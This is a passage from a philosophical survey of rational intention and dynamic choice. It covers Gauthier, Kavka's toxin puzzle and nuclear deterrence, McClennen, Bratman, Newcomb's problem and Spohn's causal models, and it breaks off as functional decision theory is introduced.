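Gauthier deals with such cases by allowing people to commit themselves to policies. A firm may make it a policy to match any price cut by a competitor. Matching one cut may cost more than it gains, but Gauthier thinks the firm should still match it if the firm remains better off than it would be with no such policy. Likewise, a farmer who makes the risky agreement for ten harvests can expect about eight good years and two bad ones, for a total of 64, compared with 50 if he works alone. He can then help his neighbour in a bad year and still do better overall.

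A lot now depends on how broadly the agent defines the policy that a commitment belongs to. The retiring farmer has one harvest left, so he fails the test if he compares helping with having given no assurance this year. He might pass if he could count all the assurances he has ever given. The broader the policy, the closer Gauthier comes to his earlier view that a bad result is no excuse for backing out.

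Gauthier firmly rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the person who carried them out, a loss greater than everything she had gained from her policy of making threats. Carrying out such a threat would be irrational, so a rational agent can't sincerely make it, even if it would almost certainly work. Gauthier also suspects that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, who could adopt a policy of resisting them.

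### Nuclear retaliation

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, examined threats of this size before he published the toxin puzzle. His main example is a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. It can't rely on a bluff, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or spies. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka calls such cases "special deterrent situations" and thinks few real ones exist, since bluffing is usually a promising option.

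Suppose that an attack on a nation would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. The chance of an attack is 10 per cent if the nation does not intend to retaliate and 0.1 per cent if it does. The intention then reduces expected deaths from 10 million to 200,000, even if the nation is sure to carry it out. But once an attack has happened, retaliating would kill 100 million people and save nobody.

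This nation would almost never have to carry out its intention, but if it did, the harm would be enormous and it would have received no benefit. The toxin agent, by contrast, always has to drink to follow through, but loses only a small part of her prize. On Gauthier's mid-1980s view the nation should retaliate, but by the 1994 test it should not, because retaliating would leave 200 million dead, while at most 100 million would have died if it had never formed the intention.

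Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention even when it would be wrong to carry it out. This conflicts with the common belief that it is always wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. For example, a man who plans a murder seems just as bad if his victim dies of a heart attack before he can act. But a deterrent intention is "self-stultifying", because if it works, it prevents the circumstances in which anyone would act on it. A person can want to have such an intention without any wish to carry it out.

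However, a good and rational leader can't form the intention to retaliate just by wanting to. If she didn't treat conclusive moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, she wouldn't be morally good, and if she did but was disposed to retaliate anyway, she wouldn't be rational. A vengeful leader could easily form the intention. Kavka infers that a good leader might have a duty to corrupt herself, for instance by undergoing re-education that would make her want revenge. He compares this to a lazy but ambitious student going to a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. A leader can also hand control to a vengeful subordinate or an automatic machine, and Kavka regards her altered future self as another such agent.

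He imagines three good people in this position. One refuses to corrupt herself and lets the disaster happen, another succeeds in corrupting herself, and the third sincerely tries but fails. He observes that we tend to most admire the one who fails.

These cases are a serious problem for the view that a rational intention always makes the act rational. Few people will believe that killing 100 million people for nothing becomes rational because it was once useful to intend it. The 1994 test avoids this result, but only by leaving a rational nation unable to form the intention that would probably have kept it safe, a consequence Gauthier accepts.

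### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen is Gauthier's closest ally. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he distinguishes several ways of planning. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will want to carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and rejects any plan she expects to abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out, even though she knows she will be tempted to abandon it.

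In the desert, a myopic traveller might overlook the problem. A sophisticated one foresees that she won't want to pay and looks for a way to bind herself to paying. A resolute one decides to pay and later does so. Greene quotes McClennen, who describes his own project as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

One argument for being resolute is that it has fewer drawbacks than binding oneself. Gauthier imagines that the toxin agent could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If the scanner would accept this as an intention to drink, it would be worth a miserable night and a day's illness to win a million dollars. Gauthier says that it must then be rational for her just to make up her mind to drink, since this gets her the same money without the miserable night. His opponents can agree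 that making up her mind would be better, if she could do it. But she would still need a reason to pick up the vial in the morning, whereas the couch would leave her no choice about drinking.

Fumagalli (2021), in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, describes the resolute approach as deciding at the first choice which course one prefers and then sticking to it. This description is closer to Gauthier's earlier view than to his 1994 test. A resolute farmer would return his neighbour's help even in a bad year, and both would gain from the agreement. But a resolute nation that had accepted a small chance of its deterrent threat failing would also launch its missiles if the threat failed.

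Fumagalli calls Gauthier, McClennen and others like them "globalists", because they judge an intention by the payoffs of the whole episode. He calls their opponents, including Kavka and Michael Bratman, "localists", because they count only what the agent can still gain, although Bratman's planning theory also gives earlier intentions some authority over later choices. Fumagalli agrees with the globalists about how to judge an intention, but denies that everyone can rationally form the intention to drink. He thinks whether someone can do so depends on how much control she has over forming and revising her intentions. Someone who knows that she always changes her mind once the money arrives can't plan to drink, however good the plan would be for a person with more self-control.

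### Can it be rational to make oneself irrational?

Parfit agrees with Gauthier that it can pay to be disposed to act against one's own interests, but he denies that this makes the acts rational. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that an armed robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him extremely irrational. The robber sees that threats no longer affect him and that he is in no state to open the safe. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

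Another of Parfit's examples is aimed at Gauthier. Two men share a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and he uses a bomb that could destroy the island to make the other work for him. The victim manages to turn himself into someone who always ignores threats, and the threats stop because his master can see this. The change was well worth the small risk. Then one day the master forgets, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut the victim has just picked. The victim knows his master means it, and he refuses.

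On Gauthier's 1986 rule, this refusal is rational because it expresses a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational to die for a coconut. The 1994 test seems to support his view, because the victim will die if he refuses, whereas he would be overworked but alive if he had never changed his disposition. However, a man who decides by that test can't free himself just by resolving to ignore threats, because he knows he would give in if refusing would kill him. He would need something like the drug that the robber's victim took.

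Gauthier considers a similar objection about the farmers and says the objector "might be" Parfit. The farmer would benefit from believing that it is rational to return his neighbour's help, so he should get himself to believe it if he can, even though the belief is false. In the same way, the traveller should try to become the sort of person who pays. If she succeeds, she will pay irrationally and be glad that she did.

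According to Gauthier, this objection is tempting because people assume that action is like belief. A useful belief can still be false, and the objector supposes that acts also have a standard of their own, which is whether they make the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this standard. He thinks we should first ask which ways of deliberating best serve an agent's aims, counting the benefits of being able to give sincere assurances as well as the results of the acts themselves. On this view, rational acts are the ones that these ways of deliberating lead to.

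Gauthier admits that the objector's position is consistent. He objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim, and that it is a mistake to accept this when another account avoids it. But his own account doesn't avoid it completely. By the end of the article he concedes that a rational agent can't make some threats and assurances that would benefit her, and that no account of reasons could guarantee that things go best as judged from every point in time. So his theory shares the fault he finds in the objector's, and its advantage is only that his agents defeat themselves less often.

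### Does a rational plan make each step rational?

Levy argues that Gauthier never shows how the rationality of the plan makes the act of drinking rational. Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is better than never intending to drink. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that the agent can't plan to form the intention and then drop it. But he doesn't think it follows that she should drink.

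Levy's main objection is that Gauthier is inconsistent. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of not forming the intention. Levy says we should then judge drinking in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking. In the afternoon, drinking brings a day of pain and not drinking brings none, so this step is irrational even though the plan is rational. Gauthier needs a reason for judging plans by their outcomes but steps by the plans they belong to, and Levy can't find one in Gauthier's work.

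A possible reply is that a step can be rational even if it isn't worth taking for its own sake. We don't call someone irrational for giving up a holiday to save for a house, even if the holiday would have been more fun. But saving the money helps to buy the house, while drinking the toxin does nothing to bring about the million. The agent needed to *intend* to drink, and by the afternoon she has already done that.

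Gauthier could also say that an agent who judged each step separately could never form the plan. Levy thinks this shows only that judging steps by their plans would be useful to her, not that it is correct. He quotes a later paper in which Gauthier himself says that the benefits of believing that one has reason to drink seem "quite irrelevant" to whether the belief is true.

This is the main point on which Levy and Gauthier disagree. Even if a belief's usefulness is irrelevant to its truth, it is less obvious that the usefulness of a way of making decisions is irrelevant to its rationality, because we make decisions to achieve our aims. Levy is right that Gauthier can't take the connection between usefulness and rationality for granted. But Levy assumes that each act must be judged by its own consequences, which is the standard Gauthier rejects.

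Levy also considers whether the agent might owe it to herself to drink, as if her intention were a promise. He replies that a promise to oneself made only for money creates no moral obligation. It creates at most a practical reason to look after her own interests, and in the afternoon she does that better by not drinking and staying well.

In his 1996 paper, Mele criticises Gauthier and McClennen over the same step, from rationally forming an intention to rationally acting on it. His earlier story about Ted, who expects to drink the toxin whatever he intends, suggests that an intention can be rational to form but not to carry out, because Ted's intention is rational at midnight but may no longer be by the afternoon. Gauthier could reply that Ted at least does nothing wrong by following through. But Mele's story doesn't help Gauthier with the harder case of the ordinary agent, who has a strong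 reason not to drink.

If Levy is right, his argument also applies to the traveller. It is irrational for her to pay, even though it was rational for her to want to be someone who would. Levy doesn't claim that this helps her to get a lift. He doesn't rule out Kavka's view that people can't intend to do something they know would be irrational.

### Changing one's preferences

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that the agent should change what she wants. If she would benefit from intending to do something she would rather not do, she has a reason to start preferring to do it. Once she has the new preference, she can follow through because that is what she now wants most, without needing a special principle about plans or dispositions.

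This proposal has a clear advantage over the others. A traveller who has come to care more about paying her rescuer than about keeping $1,000 does nothing irrational in town, even by the standards of causal decision theory. Parfit would not need to say that she had made herself irrational, and Levy would have no irrational step to object to.

The difficulty is how she could acquire the preference. MacIntosh's argument requires that people can acquire a preference because having it would benefit them, which is close to what Kavka denies about intentions. Gratitude might make the traveller want to pay, but it is much harder to see how someone offered the toxin could come to prefer a day's illness to a day's health without hiring a hypnotist, which the puzzle forbids.

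Kavka's example of the good leader shows that the change can also be dangerous. To make herself prefer retaliation, she has to become someone who values revenge above millions of innocent lives. If deterrence fails, she will launch the missiles, and by her new standards she will be right to do so.

Changing the traveller's preference also changes the problem, because paying is no longer a cost to her if she wants to pay. MacIntosh's proposal may be good advice for someone in the desert who can follow it, but it doesn't settle whether a traveller who still wants to keep her money should hand it over.

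### The Newxin puzzle

Gauthier and McClennen want to bring rationality and success closer together without changing too much else. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) constructs a choice situation to argue that their approach leads to a more radical revision of practical rationality than the debate had suggested.

Newcomb's problem could be used to challenge Gauthier's 1994 test, which restricts people only by commitments they have actually made. In James Joyce's version, the woman on her way to the bank first hears of the offer after the psychologist has made his prediction. She never resolved to refuse the $1,000, so accepting it breaks no commitment. Under the test, she should take the money, and if the psychologist knows she decides this way, he will have left her account empty.

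Someone who had resolved in advance to refuse such offers would probably have had the million. If the traveller should pay because people who would pay do better, it is hard to see why it matters that the woman at the bank never had a chance to make a resolution. Gauthier's 1986 rule covers her, because she can have the disposition to refuse without ever having thought about the offer. But under the same rule, the man on the island should keep his coconut and die.

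## Are the earlier intention and the later act one decision?

Levy's objection to Gauthier treats the plan to drink the toxin and the act of drinking it as separate, each with its own results. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. In their view, the agent makes a single decision that begins before the detector scans the agent and ends with the act, so we can't judge the act by itself.

Ordinary life gives this idea some support, because people don't usually decide again when the time comes to act. But it is hard to explain why they needn't. As Hinchman notes in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2017), an intention can make it rational for someone to follow through even if she would drop it if she reconsidered. Yet one would expect the person who has to act to settle what it is rational for her to do.

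### Bratman's regret test

Michael Bratman argues that plans have authority over later choices, but not enough to make it rational to drink the toxin. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009), an essay from the late 1990s, starts from the fact that people organise their lives and coordinate with others by making partial plans and filling them in over time. This would not work if they constantly reconsidered their plans.

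*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes a diner who enjoys a glass of wine with her dinner. A second glass would be very nice but would spoil her work later in the evening. When she thinks about her dinners in general, she prefers to have one glass, but in the middle of dinner she often prefers two, just this once. She wonders whether she could adopt a rule of one glass and rationally keep to it when she is tempted.

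If she never reconsiders the rule, Bratman has an easy answer. People have limited time and attention, so a habit of leaving plans alone usually serves them well. If she does reconsider, the rule still has a presumption in its favour, but a clear preference for something else normally defeats it. Bratman calls following a rule regardless of such preferences "policy worship". He therefore needs to explain why her preference for the second glass should not defeat the presumption.

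His explanation is that she would regret acting on it. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, states the test in two parts:

1. If the agent stuck to the plan, she would be glad of it at the plan's end.
2. If she didn't stick to it, she would regret this at the plan's end.

The diner passes both parts of the test. If she stops after one glass, she gets her work done and is glad she refused the second, and if she drinks the second, she wishes she had refused it.

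The toxin agent passes neither. If she drinks, she spends the evening ill and gains nothing, since the scanner determined at midnight whether she would get the million. If she leaves the vial alone, she is well and no poorer. She may be very glad that she *formed* the intention, but the test is whether she would be glad to have stuck to it. The same is true of a selfish traveller, who will be glad of the lift once she is home but not of having paid the fare.

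The two cases differ because the diner's preference changes temporarily, while the toxin agent's is stable. The diner prefers one glass to two both before dinner and afterwards, and prefers two only while the bottle is in front of her. At midnight, in the afternoon and in the evening, the toxin agent would rather have the million without the illness than with it.

Bratman's second argument for keeping to the rule also depends on this difference. He thinks that an attitude better represents where a person stands if it helps to organise her thought and action over time. The rule of one glass does this, while the desire for a second glass is passing. But the toxin agent's wish to stay healthy is lasting, so this argument does not show that her plan should overrule it.

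Bratman also accepts what he calls the Linking Principle, which Holton quotes. Under this principle, someone who rationally settles on an intention after deliberating, and expects to be in rational control when the time comes, won't also think that she should then abandon it. The toxin agent can work out at midnight that she would later have good reason to change her mind and would never regret it. So she can't rationally settle on drinking, which is close to what Kavka thought.

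Holton doubts that the regret test covers every case. In his example, Yuri is convinced that Tonia is the one for him whenever he is with her, and that Lara is whenever he is with Lara. He vows undying commitment each time, and the three of them no longer trust one another. It would clearly be rational for him to stick with one of the women, but he would fail part of the test whatever his temperament. If he is contented by nature, he won't regret leaving either woman, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad he stayed.

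So it can be rational to stick to a plan that fails the test. But this doesn't help justify drinking the toxin, because the toxin agent has nothing to gain by drinking, whereas Yuri has something to gain by keeping a vow from now on.

Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, looks at the more specific regret of having trusted one's own intention. The agent in the toxin puzzle, lying ill with a million dollars in the bank, could think that she was right to form the intention but foolish to keep trusting it once she had the money.

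### The injured golfer

The idea that the act completes the intention is easier to accept when both belong to one bodily movement. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) return to the golfer whose follow-through comes after the ball has left the club. They now suppose that she has a strained shoulder, which finishing the swing might injure further. She reasons that if she has hit the ball well, stopping won't spoil the shot, and if she has hit it badly, finishing the swing won't improve it. Stopping is better either way, so she plans to swing hard and stop as soon as the ball has gone.

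She then hits one bad shot after another, because a golfer who is going to stop at that point swings differently before the club reaches the ball. Her reasoning has the same form as the dominance argument for taking both boxes, and Viger and colleagues think both fail for the same reason. The golfer treats one swing as two separate acts, and the two-boxer separates the choice from the earlier events that led the predictor to foresee it.

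In a game-show version of Newcomb's problem, an oracle called Cassandra interviews each contestant before the game and correctly predicts what 99 per cent of them will choose. A single parent of three takes one box and wins the million. A graduate student in philosophy, whom Cassandra asked only about her studies, takes both boxes and finds the second one empty.

The analogy is good, but the injured golfer's mistake lay in planning to stop, not in stopping. Suppose that another golfer fully intends to follow through, and feels a stab of pain just after hitting the ball. If she can stop safely, she obviously should, and stopping won't turn a good shot into a bad one. A good swing usually comes with a full follow-through because the same movements tend to produce both. That gives a golfer no reason to finish her swing if she finds that she can stop.

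A defender of the analogy can reply that the pain came as a surprise, whereas the player has known about the $1,000 since she heard the rules. If she is someone who takes free money at the last moment, she resembles the golfer who plans to stop, even if she has never thought of it as a plan. Viger and colleagues describe a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, reasons that she must have convinced Cassandra too, and then takes both. They think she would give herself away like everyone else, and that Cassandra would be just as accurate if every player tried this.

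This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to win the jackpot by changing their mind late, but a follower of causal decision theory can accept it. It explains why players who think this way usually find the second box empty, and it doesn't show that any of them would have got more by leaving the $1,000.

The golfer also has only a fraction of a second to stop her swing, and she may be physically unable to, whereas the Newcomb player can take as long as she likes. If the player were as unable to take both boxes as a golfer is to stop a club at full speed, she would have no choice to make and would need no advice.

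### From coherence to a common cause

Viger and colleagues don't rely on the analogy alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cassandra's success is no accident. There must be signs, when she interviews a player, of how that player will choose, and a chain of causes that leads from the player's state then to her choice.
2. A choice is rational only if it fits with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions. So a rational player's choice is not independent of her psychological make-up.
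3. Her make-up also affects what Cassandra predicts, and so what is in the second box.
4. Her make-up is therefore a *common cause* of the choice and the contents of the box, which means that each depends on it although neither causes the other.
5. So the choice and the contents are not independent, and the argument for taking both boxes fails because it assumes that they are.

The first step matters to them because they agree that a player should take both boxes if Cassandra has only been lucky so far. They also think the problem makes no sense if a free choice must be completely independent of everything before it.

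Coherence alone does not favour taking one box, so the case for doing so has to come from the common cause. The philosophy student believes that she should choose the dominant option, wants as much money as possible, and takes both boxes. Her attitudes fit together, which presumably made her easy to predict.

However, when an act and a better outcome share a cause, that isn't usually a reason to choose the act. In Nozick's example of the hereditary disease, one gene causes both the illness and the love of scholarship, but this gives the son no reason to avoid an academic career. The fourth step links the player's choice to the box in the same way. To reach their conclusion, Viger and colleagues need to show why this link should matter to the player when the link through the gene shouldn't matter to the son.

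They say that the difference lies in the player's rationality, which connects the whole process, from the interview to the choice. They compare her with a friend who takes her place when she falls ill just before the show. Cassandra never interviewed the friend, so the friend's choice has nothing to do with what is in the boxes. The friend should take both boxes and hope that the player was a firm one-boxer.

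But this example also supports the other side. If the sick player can keep whatever her friend wins, she should want the friend to take both boxes, because the contents are the same whoever opens them. She would then want her friend to make the choice that Viger and colleagues tell her not to make herself.

In another of their examples, a player may take $1,000 from one box before opening the other, but lifting the first lid releases a trapdoor 99 per cent of the time and the million drops away. They suspect that few two-boxers would be tempted to lift it, and they think Newcomb's problem is much more like this case than two-boxers admit. But followers of CDT would leave the lid shut because lifting it *causes* the loss of the million. They can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where nothing they do will move the money.

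### If she had taken both boxes

Consider a woman who left the $1,000 behind and won $1,000,000. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis would say that if she had taken both boxes, she would have won $1,001,000, because the million was already in the box. Viger and colleagues say she would have won $1,000, because she would have chosen differently only if something earlier had been different, and Cassandra would have noticed it and left the box empty. Philosophers call this a *backtracking* counterfactual, because it works back from a different choice to a different past.

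The dispute about the boxes is largely over which of these two answers is right. If we hold the past fixed, taking both boxes gains the player an extra $1,000. If we backtrack, a player who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Bratman's regret test can't settle this dispute, because whether the woman is glad she left the $1,000 depends on which answer she believes.

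Lewis thought that backtracking is out of place in most contexts. On his view, when we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we should keep the past as it was and imagine a "tiny miracle", a small break in the laws of nature, just before the act. Viger and colleagues object that such a miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, and that her choice would be irrational because it would clash with her psychological history.

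They add a dilemma from the philosopher Terence Horgan. If the miracle changes Cassandra's prediction, the second box is empty, as they claim. If it doesn't, Cassandra is wrong, which goes against the stipulation that she is almost always right.

The second half of this dilemma is weak. Cassandra's record covers choices that people really make, so one mistake in an imagined case doesn't count against it. Viger and colleagues say that her success depends on laws of nature and so should extend to imagined cases. But Lewis's miracle breaks those laws, so it is no surprise if a prediction that depended on them goes wrong.

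Viger and colleagues concede that both kinds of counterfactual are legitimate ways of talking. They then cite Michael Dummett, who thought that holding the past fixed is right when discussing a choice afterwards but is no guide to making one. He said that before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore how likely it was that taking both boxes would bring him only $1,000. An evidentialist would say the same, but Viger and colleagues deny that they are defending evidential decision theory, on the grounds that the evidence here points to a real causal connection. But Nozick's son also had evidence of a real causal connection, through the gene, and it gave him no reason to play baseball.

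They still recommend leaving the $1,000 if the player can look in the second box before she chooses, because people who would leave it are the most likely to find the million. They also consider a "cooperative responder", who leaves the $1,000 if the million is there and takes it if the box is empty. Either prediction about her would come true, so they suppose that Cassandra picks one at random and that the responder wins the million half the time. That depends on the rules, since a predictor who asks only what the responder would do on seeing the million would fill the box for her.

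### Spohn's two models

Wolfgang Spohn explains why one common cause might matter when another does not. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality was "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that a follower of CDT should take one box and drink the toxin, and his argument does not rely on backward causation.

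He draws the ordinary causal model of Newcomb's problem like this, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

prediction → money ← act

In the causal graph, no arrow leads to the act, because the agent is still choosing it. The act also has no causal path to the prediction, so a follower of CDT assigns the same probability to the million being in the box whatever she does, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one.

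This model leaves out the agent's state of mind. Spohn therefore adds what he calls a decision node, which stands for the beliefs and desires that lead her to decide on one act or the other. He calls the result a *reflexive* model, because the agent now includes the causes of her own act in her picture of the situation:

decision → prediction → money

decision → act → money

The decision is now a common cause of the prediction and the act. Every causal arrow runs forward in time, as long as the agent decides before the predictor predicts.

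Suppose the predictor reads decisions correctly 95 per cent of the time, as in Spohn's earlier paper, *Dependency Equilibria* (2003). Deciding on one box then gives her a 95 per cent chance of the million, and deciding on both gives her a 5 per cent chance. The table shows what she can expect if we treat the decision and the act as separate.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Had decided on one box | $950,000 | $951,000 |
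| Had decided on both boxes | $50,000 | $51,000 |

In each row, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. But in Spohn's model people do what they have decided to do, so he compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Deciding on one box is then worth $899,000 more than deciding on both. The decision causes this difference, so a follower of CDT should care about it.

The same approach works for the toxin puzzle. In Spohn's version, where the prize is $10,000, the decision to drink causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The agent gets both the money and the sickness if she decides to drink and neither if she decides not to, and she prefers getting both. The model would also fit the hitchhiker, whose decision in the desert affects both what the driver sees in her face and whether she pays in town.

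Spohn uses three stories about smoking to show that he isn't simply an evidentialist. In the first, smoking causes cancer, so people shouldn't smoke. In the second, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire might as well smoke, since not smoking wouldn't change her genes. An evidentialist may have trouble saying so. In the third, the desire to smoke causes cancer, but smoking doesn't. Spohn says a rational person then shouldn't even have the desire, and so won't smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the third story.

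The third story has the same difficulty as the toxin puzzle. Someone who already has the desire has already run the risk, so she gains nothing by refusing a cigarette. To avoid the risk, she would have to get rid of the desire beforehand because of the harm it does, and Kavka doubted that people can change their intentions for that kind of reason.

Ellery Eells had drawn a reflexive model of Newcomb's problem thirty years earlier, but he put the common cause further back:

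unknown cause → prediction → money

unknown cause → decision → act → money

Eells argued that the agent should take both boxes in this case because she already knows what she has decided when she acts, so the act gives her no further evidence about the unknown cause or the prediction. Spohn agrees with him about this model, but proposes that the decision itself might be the common cause.

But the same reasoning seems to apply to Spohn's model. An agent who knows that she has decided on one box is in the top row of the table, where taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more to her. Spohn avoids this by leaving her knowledge of her decision out of the model she uses to decide. That is reasonable while she is still making up her mind, since she can't yet know what she will decide. As a result, though, the model is useful for working out what to decide, but adds nothing new about what to do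 afterwards.

Spohn also wants to recover an ordinary model, without the decision node, in which taking one box is still best. When he removes the decision, the prediction and the act remain correlated, so he needs an arrow between them. If the arrow ran forward in time, from the prediction to the act, he would have to delete it, because such models have no arrows leading to acts. He would then be left with the usual model of the problem, in which taking both boxes is best.

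He therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it stands for the common cause he has removed and doesn't mean that the act causes the prediction. He points it that way because an effect of the decision that came *later* than the act would keep its arrow, and he thinks timing should make no difference. A two-boxer can agree that timing makes no difference and delete both arrows. For example, if deciding on an act gives someone a headache the next day whether or not she goes through with it, the headache is a reason against deciding on the act. Once she has decided, though, it is no reason against doing it.

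In the 2003 paper, Spohn says that an agent can maximise the expected value of her decision or that of her act, and that when these require different choices, only the first is rational. The table shows how they can require different choices. Levy would reject the claim that only the first is rational, and the models don't prove it. They show what a follower of CDT should decide if she can make a decision early enough to influence the detector and then simply carry it out.

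### Is the choice still open at the last moment?

In Spohn's model, the agent decides before the detector scans her and later only carries out that decision. He also models a version of the toxin puzzle in which she decides only when the glass is in front of her. Her decision then comes too late to affect the scan, so she should decide not to drink. But he points out that the offer was for a decision made by midnight. In the 2003 paper he adds that an agent can choose when to decide as well as what to do, and that the toxin agent does better by deciding early.

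The obvious objection is that she can decide early and decide again in the afternoon. Spohn accepts that this happens. A woman may honestly promise to marry a man and two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer want to. An outside observer can say that she decided twice. But she couldn't have expected a second decision when she made the first, because someone who expects to decide again hasn't yet decided. Spohn's models show the situation as the agent sees it when she decides, so they allow only one decision for each act.

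Spohn included an imaginary dialogue in the 2003 paper because most people who heard the argument didn't believe it. His opponent says that the agent in the toxin puzzle can decide again and would be better off if she did. He answers, "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't." He doesn't deny that an agent who decides late and refuses to drink also maximises expected value, but he claims that one who decides early applies the same theory to a different model of her situation and gains more.

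This reply is partly convincing. The agent learns nothing new by the afternoon, since she already knew at midnight that the toxin would be unpleasant and that the money would be settled before she drank it. If those facts didn't stop her from deciding to drink, it isn't obvious why they should change her mind later. But at midnight she could gain the money by deciding to drink, and by the afternoon her choice affects only whether she gets ill.

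Bratman's account helps show how much of this we can accept. If the toxin agent never reconsiders, she may drink the toxin out of a generally sensible habit of carrying out her plans. But if someone asks her, with the glass in her hand, whether she would rather not drink it, her plan has only a presumption in its favour, and she wouldn't regret abandoning it. Spohn has to say that she has already gone wrong by treating whether to drink as an open question.

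Spohn calls the ability to keep such questions closed "commitment power". Ulysses would have needed a superhuman amount of it to resist the Sirens, so he was wise to have himself tied to the mast. Drinking the toxin takes some courage, and leaving $1,000 in a box takes very little. Spohn thinks a rational agent needs no rope or contract in the toxin case, because seeing that it is rational to be committed is enough to commit her. Kavka's agent couldn't see this, because she thinks she will have no reason to drink by the afternoon.

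Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn, since the player may first hear of the game when she is standing in front of the boxes. He suggests that she may have been "committed to one-box all along" and only discovers this by thinking about it. People have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have unconsidered commitments too. The predictor would have noticed how consistently rational she was and filled the box. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

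If the model works, it applies to the woman on her way to the bank, who couldn't have resolved to refuse the $1,000 before the psychologist made his prediction. But it assumes that a predictor who sees that she is rational will expect her to take one box. A lifelong two-boxer may be just as consistent, and a good predictor would expect her to take both. We would first have to know that rational people take one box, which the model was meant to show.

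Spohn was more cautious in 2003. He said only that the player *may* see herself as having decided long ago, because nobody has told her how the predictor works. The predictor may base its prediction on some earlier cause, as Eells supposed, or it may expect her to give in to temptation.

He also imagined playing the game once a day for a hundred days. Someone who is going to take both boxes on the last day has no reason to take only one the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If the predictor knows this, she ends up with $100,000, whereas a player who always took one box could have won up to $100 million. Spohn finds this absurd and thinks it casts doubt on taking both boxes even once.

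Viger and colleagues offer him what they call a friendly amendment, suggesting that a decision is a process, like a swing, and that the common cause is its first stage. The player then needn't have made up her mind before the interview, and she may change it several times afterwards. This is a more natural picture of how people decide. But if the process is still going on when she reaches the boxes, after Cassandra has seen everything she is going to see, part of it is still up to the player, and she can ask what that part will bring about.

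Their amendment also has trouble with a predictor who predicted the player's choice long before she was born. Viger and colleagues reply that such a predictor would be following a chain of causes that ends in her choice, with only the last small part in her mind. But then the common cause comes before any decision of hers, so this is Eells's model again, in which Spohn agrees that she should take both boxes. A theory that recommends one box even here needs a link between choice and prediction that doesn't depend on her deciding first. Proponents of functional decision theory claim that it has one.

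## Should an agent choose the best policy instead of the best act?

Spohn's account has trouble with a predictor who made her forecast before the player was born, because no decision of the player's could have influenced it. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The timing of the forecast doesn't matter, as long as the predictor made it by working out what the player's decision procedure would choose. A follower of FDT pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and in Newcomb's problem she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million.

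### From timeless to functional decision theory

The theory grew out of a question that Nozick put to one-boxers. They ignore dominance in Newcomb's problem but respect it in cases of hereditary disease, so what is the difference? In *Timeless Decision Theory*, which dates from 2010, Yudkowsky approaches this question through an invented medical study. Of people who chew gum, 90 per cent die of throat abscesses before they are fifty, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. But gum isn't to blame. A gene causes both the abscesses and the habit, and chewing gum offers some protection:

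| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum is better in both rows, just as taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. Gibbard and Harper thought that the two kinds of case had the same structure. Yudkowsky disagrees. He asks what a follower of causal decision theory would bind herself to do in advance. Before the prediction, she would gladly bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to leave the million. But she would never bind herself to give up gum, because that would not change her genes.

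A causalist can accept all this and say that the difference disappears once the predictor has left. Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which the difference remains. He added the results of computations to the causal diagrams that causalists use, and he treated the agent's decision as one of these results. The prediction and the act then both depend on the decision, while the gene does not.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this idea into FDT in 2017. They think of a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and yields an act. When she chooses, she should ask which output of this function would yield the best outcome. This means considering what would happen if her actual method gave a different answer, rather than if she decided by some other method.

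Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Two people who reason exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so two followers of CDT both defect and get $1,000 each. A follower of FDT reasons that her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches. She would get more if they both cooperated than if they both defected, so she cooperates.

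### How a prediction can depend on a later choice

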